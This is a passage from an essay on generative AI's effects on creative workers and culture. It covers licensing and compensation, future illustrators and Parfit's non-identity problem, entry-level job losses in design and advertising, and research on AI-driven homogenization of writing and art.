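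On that premise, however, the injured party is the reader. Authors' income matters to this argument only because the public wants them to keep writing, so the argument doesn't apply to an author who loses half her income but writes just as much. The evidence so far also offers it little support, since established writers' output of books written without AI has held steady and readers have gained slightly from the extra choice.

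Kang quotes a practical worry from Authors Alliance, which usually defends fair use, that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it." If courts let copyright owners block large amounts of competing work that copies nothing, a publisher could try the same argument against fan fiction or cheap self-publishing. Chhabria would answer that no other technology comes near AI's capacity to flood a market. That is probably true of technologies before 2022, but it is an uncomfortable basis for a permanent rule, which would also apply to later ones.

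### Where the gains go

Another argument is that a handful of companies gain from AI competition while hundreds of thousands of people lose. When a thousand small bakeries compete, the gains spread among many owners and customers, and a bakery that loses one year may win the next. An illustrator is unlikely ever to own a large enough share of an AI model to make up for her lost commissions.

As long as developers compete on price, however, most of the benefit goes to users, some of whom are small publishers, charities or other artists. In the example of the 4-cent picture, the developer receives 4 cents and the customer saves almost $200. Users would get a smaller share of the benefit if a few developers drove out the alternatives and then raised their prices.

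People also disagree about which rule would concentrate the gains. The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, argues that OpenAI's unlicensed copying is itself a competition problem. The Justice Department believes compulsory licensing would be worse, because perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford the fees, and a disproportionate share would go to old media companies with huge archives. Both could be right, since free copying helps a company that already has the most users and expensive licences favour the richest.

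Even if the gains are concentrated, that can't be what makes the illustrator's loss a wrong, because she would lose the same $15,000 if a million small firms shared the profits. Concentration does affect who should pay if she is owed something, since a few very profitable companies are easier to tax than millions of people who each saved a little on pictures.

### Owed help, though nobody did wrong

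An illustrator who loses work to a licensed generator might be owed help even if nobody has wronged her. Most people would agree that when a flood ruins houses in a town, the rest of the country should help the residents, although nobody has wronged them.

If a developer wronged an illustrator, it owes her compensation based on the damage, whereas any help the public owes her depends on what she needs. An illustrator whose income falls from $200,000 to $150,000 has lost more than one whose income falls from $25,000 to $10,000, and would have the larger claim for a wrong, but the second needs help far more.

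The illustrator can also ask for help as a matter of fairness, not just charity. Mill justified competition by its benefit to everyone, but the losses fall on the people who are outcompeted. It seems fair for those who benefit to bear part of those losses. From 1962 the United States gave retraining and income support to workers who had lost jobs to imports, although hardly anyone believed that a family buying a foreign car had wronged them.

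Helping on these grounds gives artists no special standing. An illustrator who loses her living to AI has the same claim as a typist who does, and arguably the same as an illustrator who loses it to arthritis. Some artists will find this insulting, because they want people to acknowledge that a company took something from them. If a company did copy their pictures without asking, they have a separate complaint about the copying, which they would have even if they had lost no work.

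## Is anything owed to people who have not started creating yet?

A twelve-year-old who wants to become an illustrator owns the copyright in her school drawings, but no developer will offer her a licence fee for them. She may start looking for commissions in about 2036, in a market that deals signed in the 2020s helped to shape. She is the clearest case of someone licence fees leave out, because she had no book to register, whereas an author who missed out on the *Bartz* settlement could in principle have registered her book in time.

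Suppose a licensed generator costs every illustrator $1,000 a year in lost commissions, and its developer pays working illustrators $5,000 each, once. An illustrator who retires in three years gains $2,000 overall. Someone who starts illustrating after the payment and works for forty years loses $40,000 and receives no fee.

The best reply is that she will eventually own works and can license them then. *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (Lutes, 2025) collects essays by ten economists, whose views are their own and not the U.S. Copyright Office's. They point out that better models currently depend on growing amounts of human-made material, so a market for new work may develop. In Luo and colleagues' model of an image platform, creators who receive a share of AI revenue earn more from their data as the generator improves, even as it takes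 the last of their sales.

But both creators in that model already have work to offer, and no new creators join. If the platform pays each creator according to how much her work improves the generator, those whose work adds little may not earn enough to stay. A beginner whose pictures resemble millions already in the collection would probably be one of them.

### Fewer reasons to train

Becoming an illustrator or a composer takes years, and people decide whether to train partly based on what they expect to earn. Suppose a course costs $30,000 in fees and lost wages. One graduate in ten earns $400,000 more over her career than she would have elsewhere, and the other nine earn nothing extra. The average gain is $40,000, so the course is worth taking. If competition from AI cuts the successful graduate's extra income by 30 per cent, the average gain falls to $28,000, and a student who cares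 only about money will choose something else.

Economists justify copyright in a similar way, arguing that without it an author may never recover the cost of writing a novel. In the Lutes volume, Michael Smith and Rahul Telang draw on research into internet piracy, which found that an illegal copy replaced less than one sale on average, but that the lost revenue still reduced the amount and quality of new work.

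Licence fees can offset such a loss only for people who expect to receive them. A fee for a novel published in 2005 comes too late to affect whether that novel was written. It encourages a student to write today only if she expects similar fees for her own future books, and the fee for one more book in a familiar genre is likely to be small.

People also create for pleasure and recognition, which Smith and Telang treat as incentives that work like pay. If the student in the example values the work itself at $5,000, she will still take the course. But she can't pay rent with that pleasure, so students with family money can act on it more easily than others. A fall in pay may therefore change who becomes an artist before it changes how many people do.

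The economists do not estimate how many people AI would deter from creating. American artists' average earnings had hardly changed by 2023, so until recently students had little to react to.

### Where beginners learn the work

Many people learn creative work by being paid to do its simplest parts. A junior designer resizes an advertisement for twenty websites, and a new copywriter drafts product descriptions for someone senior to correct. The employer gets useful work and the junior gets practice. If AI does the resizing for almost nothing, an employer who hires a junior to do it is paying only for her practice, and she may take her new skills to a competitor. Each employer then has a reason to stop hiring beginners and recruit people trained elsewhere. If they all do this, they will eventually run short of experienced staff.

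The best-known evidence on junior jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the American payroll company ADP. The study follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to language models.

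Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations therefore ended about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the rest. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

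The gap was 15 per cent in data up to July 2025 and has widened since. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but young people did not leave those jobs any faster than other jobs. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks to AI, and it was steepest in the states where people used Claude most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what beginners have, more easily than knowledge that comes from practice.

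The researchers do not claim that AI caused the pattern they describe. Employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed group, but by only 9 points after they allowed for the share of college graduates in each occupation. The smaller drop could mean that something else has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or that AI replaces what colleges teach. A government survey also shows a gap of only about 2 points between these groups from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data, although the two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services.

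Iscenko and Millet (2026) reject the claim that AI is to blame. Another possible cause is the rise in interest rates, which began in March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that rates do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. In their later data, allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the result, and the gap kept growing after rates peaked. The reply is good but not conclusive, because their measure of sensitivity mainly reflects goods-producing industries and may miss how higher rates affect office work.

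Payroll records also leave out freelancers, so the study covers few illustrators or novelists.

### Junior jobs in advertising and design

Most of the evidence from creative trades is about advertising. The IPA (2026), which represents British advertising agencies, found that creative and other non-media agencies employed 14.3 per cent fewer people in September 2025 than a year earlier. Media agencies, which plan and buy advertising space, employed 2.4 per cent more. Across all IPA members, the number of employees aged 25 and under fell by 19.2 per cent, from 3,632 to 2,936, according to Research Live's *UK advertising industry headcount declines, finds IPA census*. The number of older employees fell by about 5 per cent. The Media Leader reports that the share of agencies with trainees or apprentices fell from 56 to 43.4 per cent.

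American agencies show a similar change. SmartBrief's *Redefining junior level agency positions in the Age of AI* reports that workers aged 20 to 24 now make up a little over 6 per cent of agency staff, down from just over 10 per cent a few years ago, while total employment has stayed fairly flat. It attributes part of the change to mergers and pressure on profits.

It's Nice That's *Starting a creative career has never felt harder* reports that Represent, a design recruiter, handled 118 junior roles in 2016 and 22 in 2026 up to early November. These figures cover only one recruiter, and the article also cites Covid and unstable finances as causes of the decline.

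People in creative trades do think AI is involved in the loss of entry-level jobs. D&AD (2026), a British organisation known for its design and advertising awards, reports that AI now does the repetitive work that juniors used to learn from. Its report draws on 197 conversations with creative leaders in 30 countries, according to *D&AD has a stark message for creatives* (May, 2026). A pilot study at Massey University in New Zealand, based on ten interviews, raised the same concern, according to NZ Herald's *How generative AI could spell end to entry-level creative roles* (2026). Such interviews are good evidence of how the work has changed, but they can't show how many of the lost jobs are due to AI and how many to a weak advertising market.

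Adobe's *How AI is redistributing creative work* (2026) found that American demand for dedicated creative roles had risen, and that the work was moving from producing first versions towards choosing between them and directing. Adobe sells AI tools, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. Even if the finding is right, the change may not help beginners, because agencies used to give them the first versions to produce.

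The loss of junior jobs matters less in some arts than in others. Novelists have rarely started in junior jobs writing fiction, though many have learned to write to a deadline in journalism or copywriting.

### When starting gets cheaper

The opposing argument is that AI lets more people start creating. The Lutes volume describes an aspiring singer who cannot afford a good song from a professional songwriter but can use an AI-generated one to make a record that would otherwise not exist. A beginner can now get a rough edit, a backing track or criticism of a draft without paying anyone or knowing anyone in the business. *AI as “Co-founder”* (2025) finds that generative AI has mainly encouraged small firms to enter markets, contrary to fears that it would favour large ones. The study covers businesses in general, not artists, but the reasoning applies to artists too.

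AI could also increase the demand for human work by lowering prices. If an illustration takes half the time and sells for half the price, and customers buy twice as many, illustrators will work the same total hours. If customers buy three times as many, there will be work for more illustrators.

Digital technology tested music in a similar way. Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel write in the same volume that revenue from recorded music fell by half as file-sharing spread, yet musicians did not release less new music, and what they released was good by the standards of recent decades. Recording, distribution and promotion had also become much cheaper.

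Lower costs help most where nobody can predict success. Suppose one song in a thousand becomes a favourite and nobody can tell in advance which. If the number of new songs rises from 10,000 to 30,000, listeners get 30 favourites instead of 10, and some will come from people who could not afford to record before.

### Sousa and the phonograph

People have also been wrong before about machines ending musicianship. In *The Menace of Mechanical Music* (1906), the American bandleader John Philip Sousa predicted that once people could hear music at home without effort, they would stop learning to play. He expected amateur musicians to disappear eventually, along with professional teachers.

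Amateurs did not disappear, and generations of jazz and rock musicians learned by copying records of players they could never have heard in person. But Sousa was partly right. Families came to rely less on their own playing for music at home, and thousands of musicians who had accompanied silent films lost their jobs when sound films arrived in the late 1920s, so young players in the mid-1930s had fewer orchestras to join than their parents had.

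Sousa also complained that the makers of records and piano rolls paid composers nothing. Congress dealt with that complaint in 1909. Once a composer had allowed one mechanical recording of a song, anyone could make another for two cents a copy. The payment was fair to composers, but it did not affect whether children would still learn the violin.

The precedent is weaker for AI because the earlier technologies still depended on new musicians and songwriters. A phonograph could play only what a musician had already performed, and file-sharing spread songs that people had written, but a music generator can produce the song itself. A singer who uses an AI-generated backing track therefore has more reason for optimism, based on this history, than the young songwriter she might have hired instead.

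### Whom has AI made worse off?

Suppose the pessimists are right, and a woman who wants to paint for a living in 2150 has worse prospects than painters would have had without generative AI. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that claims such as "AI has harmed her" are often false, even when they seem obvious.

Every person grew from one particular egg and sperm. If your parents had conceived a month later, their child would have been someone else. Large changes in technology or policy affect where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, and therefore who is born. These effects spread until, after a few centuries, nobody alive would have been born without the change. Parfit asked how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

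The painter in 2150 probably could not make that claim about AI. Without AI, her parents would probably never have existed, and neither would she. If her life is worth living, AI has not made her worse off, because she would otherwise never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

Parfit proposed that if the same number of people will live in either case, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than those who would have lived instead. Someone can therefore object to a bleak artistic life in 2150 without identifying anyone who was harmed. But compensation would then have no purpose, since nobody has suffered a loss for the money to make up.

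None of this applies to the twelve-year-old. She would exist with or without the licensing deals, so they can make her life worse than it would otherwise have been. Children born in the next few years are in nearly the same position, because deals signed today will alter few of next year's births. The problem emerges gradually and grows with each decade.

AI may also change who becomes an artist, which is different from changing who exists. If 300 out of 100,000 twelve-year-olds would have made a living from illustration without AI, but only 200 will with it, then at least 100 who would have been illustrators will do something else, and some of them will be worse off. They will be hard to compensate because nobody will know who they are, but they will still have lost something. Some of the 200 may have become illustrators only because AI tools were cheap, and they will have gained.

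But if Mill is right that working illustrators have no right to be free of competitors, children who might have become illustrators have no such right either. In the example, each child loses a one-in-a-thousand chance of an illustrator's career, and may gain more than that from cheap pictures and music. So nobody owes these children the market that illustrators had in 2020. They have a stronger claim that the people who decide on licensing should consider their interests, since they will live with the results for longer and cannot bargain or vote.

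### Who could accept the deal for them?

An illustrator who signs a licence waives only her own complaint about the use of her pictures. Working illustrators as a group can't waive the complaints of future illustrators, because the two groups' interests conflict. An illustrator with three years left in her career gains from the same deal that costs a newcomer $40,000.

Parfit considered whether people in the distant future might waive their complaints about our choice if they knew they owed their existence to it and were glad to be alive. The twelve-year-old has no such reason to waive her complaint about the deal, because she would have been born anyway.

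Parents can agree to some things for a child, such as a contract for a young actor, but even then the law limits their control. California requires employers to put 15 per cent of a child performer's gross earnings into a trust that the parents cannot spend. The acting contract also concerns work the child is already doing, while the licensing deals concern the state of a whole profession ten years from now.

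Trusteeship is a better comparison, because trustees regularly act for people who do not yet exist. A trustee holds property for others, the beneficiaries, and must manage it for their good. If a family trust includes future grandchildren, the living members cannot simply agree to divide the money among themselves. An English statute of 1958 comes about as close as the law does to letting unborn people waive their rights. It lets a court approve a change to a trust on behalf of unborn beneficiaries, but only if the change benefits them.

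Licensing differs from a family trust in two ways. Future illustrators own no share of the market for illustration, so there is no property to hold in trust for them. Also, a trustee normally may not profit from her own decisions, while a record label or a retiring illustrator signs a licence to make money.

A public body could still do part of a trustee's job. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner for future generations who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but cannot veto their decisions. A similar commissioner for copyright policy could speak for people who have not yet started creating.

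Such a trustee would not necessarily oppose licensing. She would have to weigh the benefit to a singer who can now make a record against the harm to a songwriter who loses a customer, and the evidence does not yet show which kind of newcomer will be more common. But she would probably ask for terms that present owners have little reason to demand, such as trainee places at companies that use the generator, or money for new artists. She would also want licences to expire after a few years, while an illustrator about to retire would rather have a larger fee for a permanent one. Expiry would let people who enter the trade later negotiate knowing what the technology has done to it.

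## Does generative AI make culture more uniform, and can anyone be paid for that?

Some critics of generative AI fear that new work will become more alike if millions of writers, musicians and illustrators take ideas from a few models. That would be a loss for everyone, including people who never create anything. Nobody owns a culture's variety, so no licence fee would compensate people for losing it.

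There is good evidence that people's work becomes more alike when they all use the same tool for the same task. The evidence is much weaker for whole markets and art forms, where cheap production also lets people try more things.

### Better stories that are more alike

Much of this research builds on an experiment that Doshi and Hauser reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024). They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had been offered AI ideas.

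Readers rated stories 8.1 per cent more novel when their writers could get five ideas from AI, and 9 per cent higher for "usefulness", which covered how well a story suited its audience and whether a publisher might want it. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most, and the top scorers gained almost nothing. But the stories written with access to AI ideas were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better while readers get a narrower range of stories.

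To measure likeness, they used embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The standard way to compare two lists, a and b, is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies each number in one list by its partner in the other and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The similarity is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and about 0 for lists with nothing in common.

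Doshi and Hauser scored each story's similarity to the average of the others in its group, multiplied by 100. Access to one AI idea raised the score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The unaided stories' scores spanned 8.1 points, so the shift was about a tenth of that range, and nobody could notice it by reading a single story.

The effect may grow as more people use the same tool. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) finds that when all AI users work with the same agent, individual pieces get better and take less effort, but the pieces become less varied as more people use it. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), which pools earlier experiments, also finds that work made with AI is more creative and that, in some settings, ideas are less varied. The results differ a great deal between experiments.

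The differences may be partly due to how developers fine-tune their models. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023) compared essays people wrote with GPT-3 and with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further on people's ratings of its answers. InstructGPT made the essays more alike and GPT-3 did not, although the two models contributed similar amounts of text.

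### Seventy models and one river

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users to more than 70 language models, 50 times each. For each model and request, they averaged the similarity of all pairs of answers. The average was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river and a smaller group to a weaver.

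As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues note that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is far too easy, since any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and vocabulary. They instead compared answers that met the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical pair scored between 0.70 and 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

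Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the request about time with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6 per cent. There were many rarer images, including glaciers, candles and calligraphers. Of the twelve topics they tried, time produced some of the least varied answers. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither team measured how often they do so today, so it is unclear whether the models' answers are more monotonous than people's. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but dropped them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

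*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compares AI stories with human ones. The researchers took 10,272 published short stories, worked out a prompt that might have led to each, and gave the prompts to five leading models. They then described every story by 304 features, such as how far it jumps around in time. The AI stories clustered together, while the human stories varied more and combined narrative choices in rarer ways. AI stories tended to spell out their themes and follow a single tidy plot, while human authors used more flashbacks and left their heroes' choices more morally ambiguous.

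The comparison somewhat favours the human authors. An editor had chosen their stories for an anthology, whereas nobody selected the best of the AI stories. The researchers also picked features that helped tell the sources apart. Still, the comparison closely resembles the change readers would see if a few models replaced thousands of authors. The problem also extends beyond English. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) reports that popular Chinese models produced novels with very similar plots, in which a hero sets out, defeats an enemy and triumphs.

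### Petitions, papers and pictures

In experiments, researchers assign people a tool, but outside the laboratory people can ignore it or use a different one. The clearest field evidence comes from the petition website Change.org. In October 2023 it fully launched a petition-drafting tool in the United States, Britain and Canada, eleven weeks before Australia. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) used this gap to compare the countries.

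Access to the tool raised the average similarity between petitions from 0.240 by 0.056, or 23 per cent. Petitions also became about 50 per cent longer. Verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became more common in titles, where "stop" and "let" had previously been the most common. Independent readers thought the writing was better, but the petitions did not attract more signatures or comments. Change.org is close to a worst case for variety, because everyone who used the tool relied on one model with the same hidden instructions.

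Press reports suggest a similar change in American college admissions essays. Design Observer (2026) describes research by the neuroscientist Adam Green, who found that after chatbots spread, "suddenly everyone's life got a lot more similar". Academic papers show much less sign of it. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) counted recurring four-word phrases in papers from a large conference on human-computer interaction. From 2009 to 2020, about 0.39 per cent of phrases appeared in at least two papers. The share rose to between 0.42 and 0.45 per cent from 2021 to 2025, but it began rising before researchers could have used generative AI to write their papers, and it fell back to 0.39 per cent in 2026. This method would not detect papers that express similar ideas in different words.

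The evidence on novels so far concerns how much they borrow from earlier books. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for expressions that occur in at most five books on Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the internet. Among the best-selling self-published novels, those with substantial AI text reused more of these rare expressions than those with none. This reuse makes the novels less original, but it doesn't show whether they resemble one another.

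The best evidence against greater uniformity comes from pictures. In *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) followed 31,076 artists on an online platform from August 2021 to December 2023. They plotted the subject of each picture as a point on a map of ideas, drew a boundary around all the points, and counted the pictures on the boundary as novel. After Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out, artists who used AI produced a larger total number of novel pictures than similar artists who did not.

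Artists who used AI made more novel pictures by producing more pictures of every kind, but a smaller share of each artist's output was novel. An artist who once made 100 pictures, four of them novel, might now make 300, six of them novel. The novel pictures were also spread more evenly among artists. The top tenth of AI users made nearly 35 per cent of the group's novel pictures before the tools arrived and about 23 per cent by the end of 2023.

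This means culture contains more ideas, but they are harder to find. Zhou and colleagues deliberately ignored visual style, so their map would not show whether a thousand new subjects had all been painted with the same glossy finish. Buyers of stock images also seem to have gained. Stanford's business school says Goldberg and Lam found that AI images brought more variety to the platform they studied. In a draft revised in May 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel put readers' gain from AI books at 7 per cent in 2025. Readers can gain from the extra choice even if the average pair of books has become more alike.

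### Lights and sweets

Work can become more alike by moving towards a common middle or towards one culture's habits. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans. They all wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, then wrote an email asking their boss for leave. About half had GPT-4o completing their sentences as they typed.

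The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. To see which group's writing had moved more towards the other's, the researchers compared essays written with AI in one country with essays written without it in the other. AI moved the Indian essays towards unaided American writing nearly twice as far as it moved the American essays towards unaided Indian writing, though both shifts were small.

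The AI suggestions affected more than which dishes people named. A simple program correctly identified an email author's country 83 per cent of the time when people wrote alone, but only 60 per cent when they had suggestions. Corrected grammar does not explain the drop, because AI reduced mistakes by similar amounts in both countries.

One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with AI, liked Diwali "because of the lights and sweets" and praised its happiness and warmth. The first food the AI suggested was always pizza or sushi. None of the essays Indians wrote alone named sushi as a favourite food, but three written with AI suggestions did. Only 24 Indians wrote alone, so this difference may be due to chance, and a newer model might suggest other foods.

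Other studies find a similar tendency in finished AI work. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, had a small OpenAI model write 50 stories for each of 236 countries and found uniform narratives and national stereotypes. *Bias beyond Borders* (2025) tested music generators on regional genres. In five of six genres, Mureka's music was closer to pop and rock than to real examples of the genre. The same was true of Suno's music for opera and the ghazal, a form of sung love poetry popular in South Asia.

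### Making the output more varied

Some of this is easy to change. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to answer as "a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery", the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 to about 35 per cent. But the number of distinct ideas hardly rose, and the researchers did not check whether the metaphors were good.

*AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) gave a model short biographies of imaginary authors before asking it to write fiction in the style of prize-nominated novels. The average similarity between texts fell from 0.682 to 0.580. Texts from the same biography scored 0.71, which suggests that the variety came from using many biographies. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) applies a similar idea to Doshi and Hauser's experiment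 by taking story ideas from different AI characters.

Most people will never write a biography for their chatbot. A developer could supply one at little cost without users seeing it, but would do so only if it preferred varied answers to the safe ones that users tend to rate highly.

Competition may also limit uniformity. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) points out that much of the evidence of uniformity comes from laboratories or early use. It models people who use AI while competing for attention. A novelist whose plot matches a thousand others shares her readers with them, so she has a reason to change it. But college applicants also compete, and their essays seem to have converged, perhaps because applicants don't see one another's essays.

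### Does licensing help or hurt variety?

Nobody has measured how licensing affects cultural variety. The pattern of deals is not encouraging, because developers mostly approach owners of large archives in widely spoken languages and are much less likely to approach, for example, a publisher of Basque poetry. OpenAI's early agreements with publishers outside the English-speaking world were with Axel Springer in Germany, *Le Monde* in France and Prisa in Spain.

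The reason is commercial. Faroese has about 70,000 speakers, while German has more than 90 million. The first few hundred Faroese novels would probably improve a model's Faroese far more than a few hundred extra German novels would improve its German. But if better writing in their language were worth a dollar a year to each speaker, the Faroese novels would bring in about $70,000 a year and the German ones more than $90 million. Finding whoever owns the rights to the Faroese novels and paying lawyers could use up the whole $70,000.

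A rule that requires a licence for every work could therefore leave small languages out of models, whereas a developer that takes whatever is online picks up at least some text in languages such as Faroese. A collective licence or a levy would do less damage. Even where small rights holders are paid, the fees may reward the wrong work, since in Dai and colleagues' model the market underpays original creators the most.

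Some communities would rather not give their data to large technology companies. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of people reading aloud in te reo Māori and used the recordings to build its own speech recognition. It has refused to hand them to large technology companies, and shares its data under a licence that requires projects to benefit Māori. This gives the community control over tools built with its recordings, but does not stop young Māori from using a chatbot that answers in English.

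More data alone would not fix the uniformity either. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, GPT-4o made Indian suggestions once participants' own words had established an Indian setting, so it had evidently learned something about India, but it still suggested pizza by default. InstructGPT made essays more alike because of something OpenAI did after the original training. Licensing ten thousand Tamil novels might improve the Tamil a model writes on request without changing what it suggests to everyone else.

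A rights holder could also try to negotiate the product's defaults. A national library, for example, might license its collection only if the product refers first to local festivals and food for users in that country, but few rights holders could get such a term.

### Who has lost something?

Suppose a tradition such as ghazal singing does lose most of its singers and audience to generated songs that sound like pop. The singers who lose work can complain about that, but it is less clear who can complain about the loss of the tradition.

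In *Individuals, Groups, and Rights to Public Goods* (1988), the legal philosopher Denise Réaume distinguishes public goods such as clean air from participatory goods, which people value partly because others take part. Economists call clean air a public good because nobody can easily keep it from anyone else, but each person breathes it separately, and the last person on earth could still enjoy it. Conversation in a living language is a participatory good, and so is a team game, where playing with the others is itself what you enjoy.

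The variety of novels in a bookshop is more like clean air, because a reader can enjoy it alone and, if it shrinks, can describe her loss without mentioning other readers. Ghazal singing is closer to a participatory good. At a traditional gathering, listeners call out their appreciation and ask to hear a couplet again, and a recording gives them only part of that experience.

Réaume argues that only a group could have a right to a participatory good, because nobody can enjoy such a good as an individual.

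Joseph Raz reaches a similar result by a different argument in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He holds that a person has a right when their interest is by itself a sufficient reason to place someone else under a duty. One listener's interest in a flourishing musical tradition is too slight to oblige thousands of people to keep singing, or a company to redesign its product, but many listeners' interests together may be enough. Raz calls a right based on such combined interests a collective right, and gives national self-determination as an example. The right still exists only for the sake of individuals, although no single individual's interest could justify it.

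Jeremy Waldron argues in *Can Communal Goods Be Human Rights?* (1987) that some goods, such as solidarity or conviviality, have no value to one person that we can describe separately from their value to the others. A party is convivial for each guest because it is convivial for the rest. No one can sensibly say how much of the conviviality belongs to any one guest, so Waldron doubts that individual rights are a suitable way to claim such goods.

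If these philosophers are right, a singer who licenses her recordings sells only permission to copy them. She can't sell the tradition's future, because no part of it belongs to her. No part of it belongs to any individual listener either, so listeners can't charge the developer for a share.

A collective right also requires someone to owe the duty, which is hard to establish here because much of the change comes from free choices. Each petitioner chose to press a button, and each Indian writer could have replaced the suggested "sushi". Forbidding Indians to accept the suggestion would be an odd way to defend Indian culture. Traditions have also always changed by borrowing. The ghazal began in Arabic and reached Urdu through Persian, and listeners who come to prefer something else have no duty to keep listening to it.

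Under Raz's test, developers may have a narrower duty to change what their products suggest first. This would burden developers and users little, and anyone who wanted to write about pizza still could. Because the burden is light, the modest interests of millions of people might be enough to justify it, whereas a ban on the product would need far more justification.

International law makes governments responsible for protecting cultural variety. UNESCO's 2005 convention on the diversity of cultural expressions, which has more than 150 parties, recognises that books, films and music have cultural as well as commercial value. It affirms that states may support their own culture, for example with public money, but it gives a reader or a singer no claim against a company.

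### What a cheque can replace

If a group has lost something, can money make up for it? In *Theories of Compensation* (1989), the political philosopher Robert Goodin distinguishes two kinds of compensation. The first gives people new means to the ends they already had, as when someone who has lost the use of her legs receives a wheelchair and a ramp. The second offers them different ends that leave them equally satisfied overall, as when she receives enough money to take up pleasures that don't involve moving around.

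Goodin thinks the first kind is better even if the person would rate her life equally highly after either. People organise their lives around particular projects and attachments, and someone who receives a substitute has to become, to some extent, a person who wants other things. He concludes that we should be slow to inflict losses that only the second kind could make up for, and that a promise to pay afterwards does not make them acceptable.

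Suppose a levy raises $1 million a year for the 50,000 people who care about a declining song tradition. Each could get a cheque for $20 and spend it on a modest dinner. The dinner may be worth $20 to them, but the tradition would go on shrinking. In Goodin's terms, the cheques offer people other ends. The same million could pay 20 teachers $50,000 each, which would replace lost means, because people who wanted to sing and listen could go on doing so.

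Paying for practice can work even when the practice has nearly died out. Ned Maddrell, the last native speaker of Manx, the Celtic language of the Isle of Man, died in 1974, but enthusiasts had already learned the language from the last speakers and recorded them. The island has had a primary school that teaches in Manx since 2001, and about 2,000 people say they know some of the language. They mostly speak it as a second language, so the revival has restored the practice but not everything that went with it.

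Money can pay for lessons and halls but not for an audience that cares. If hardly anyone turns up, a funded tradition may survive only as a display for visitors. Goodin's objection to substitutes also applies more strongly to some people than to others. A woman who has sung ghazals for forty years has built her life around them, and money can't replace them. Someone who hears one at a wedding every few years may be fully compensated by $20 and a different song.

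### Adding up a loss to culture

An individualist will object that a culture has no feelings. If losing a tradition is bad, it is bad for the people who sang, listened or might have done so, and the total loss is the sum of their losses. Raz would agree that only people's lives matter in the end. The remaining disagreement is over whether the individual losses can be measured one at a time and then added.

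Individual payments sometimes fail to cover the full value of something people share. Imagine a group of 100 singers, each of whom would pay $10 a year for every other member she can sing with. With everyone present, membership is worth $990 to each singer and $99,000 to the whole group. Suppose a buyer pays them to leave one by one. The first singer accepts $990. The second has only 98 companions left, so she accepts $980, and the last has nobody to sing with and leaves for nothing. The buyer pays $49,500 in total, half of what the group was worth, even though each singer received what membership was worth to her when she left.

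The individualist can still get the right figure, $990 each, by asking all 100 how much they would need to be paid to give up the whole group together. The example is therefore consistent with the view that cultural losses are losses to people, but it shows that separate bargains can underprice those losses, as they did for the thousand illustrators.

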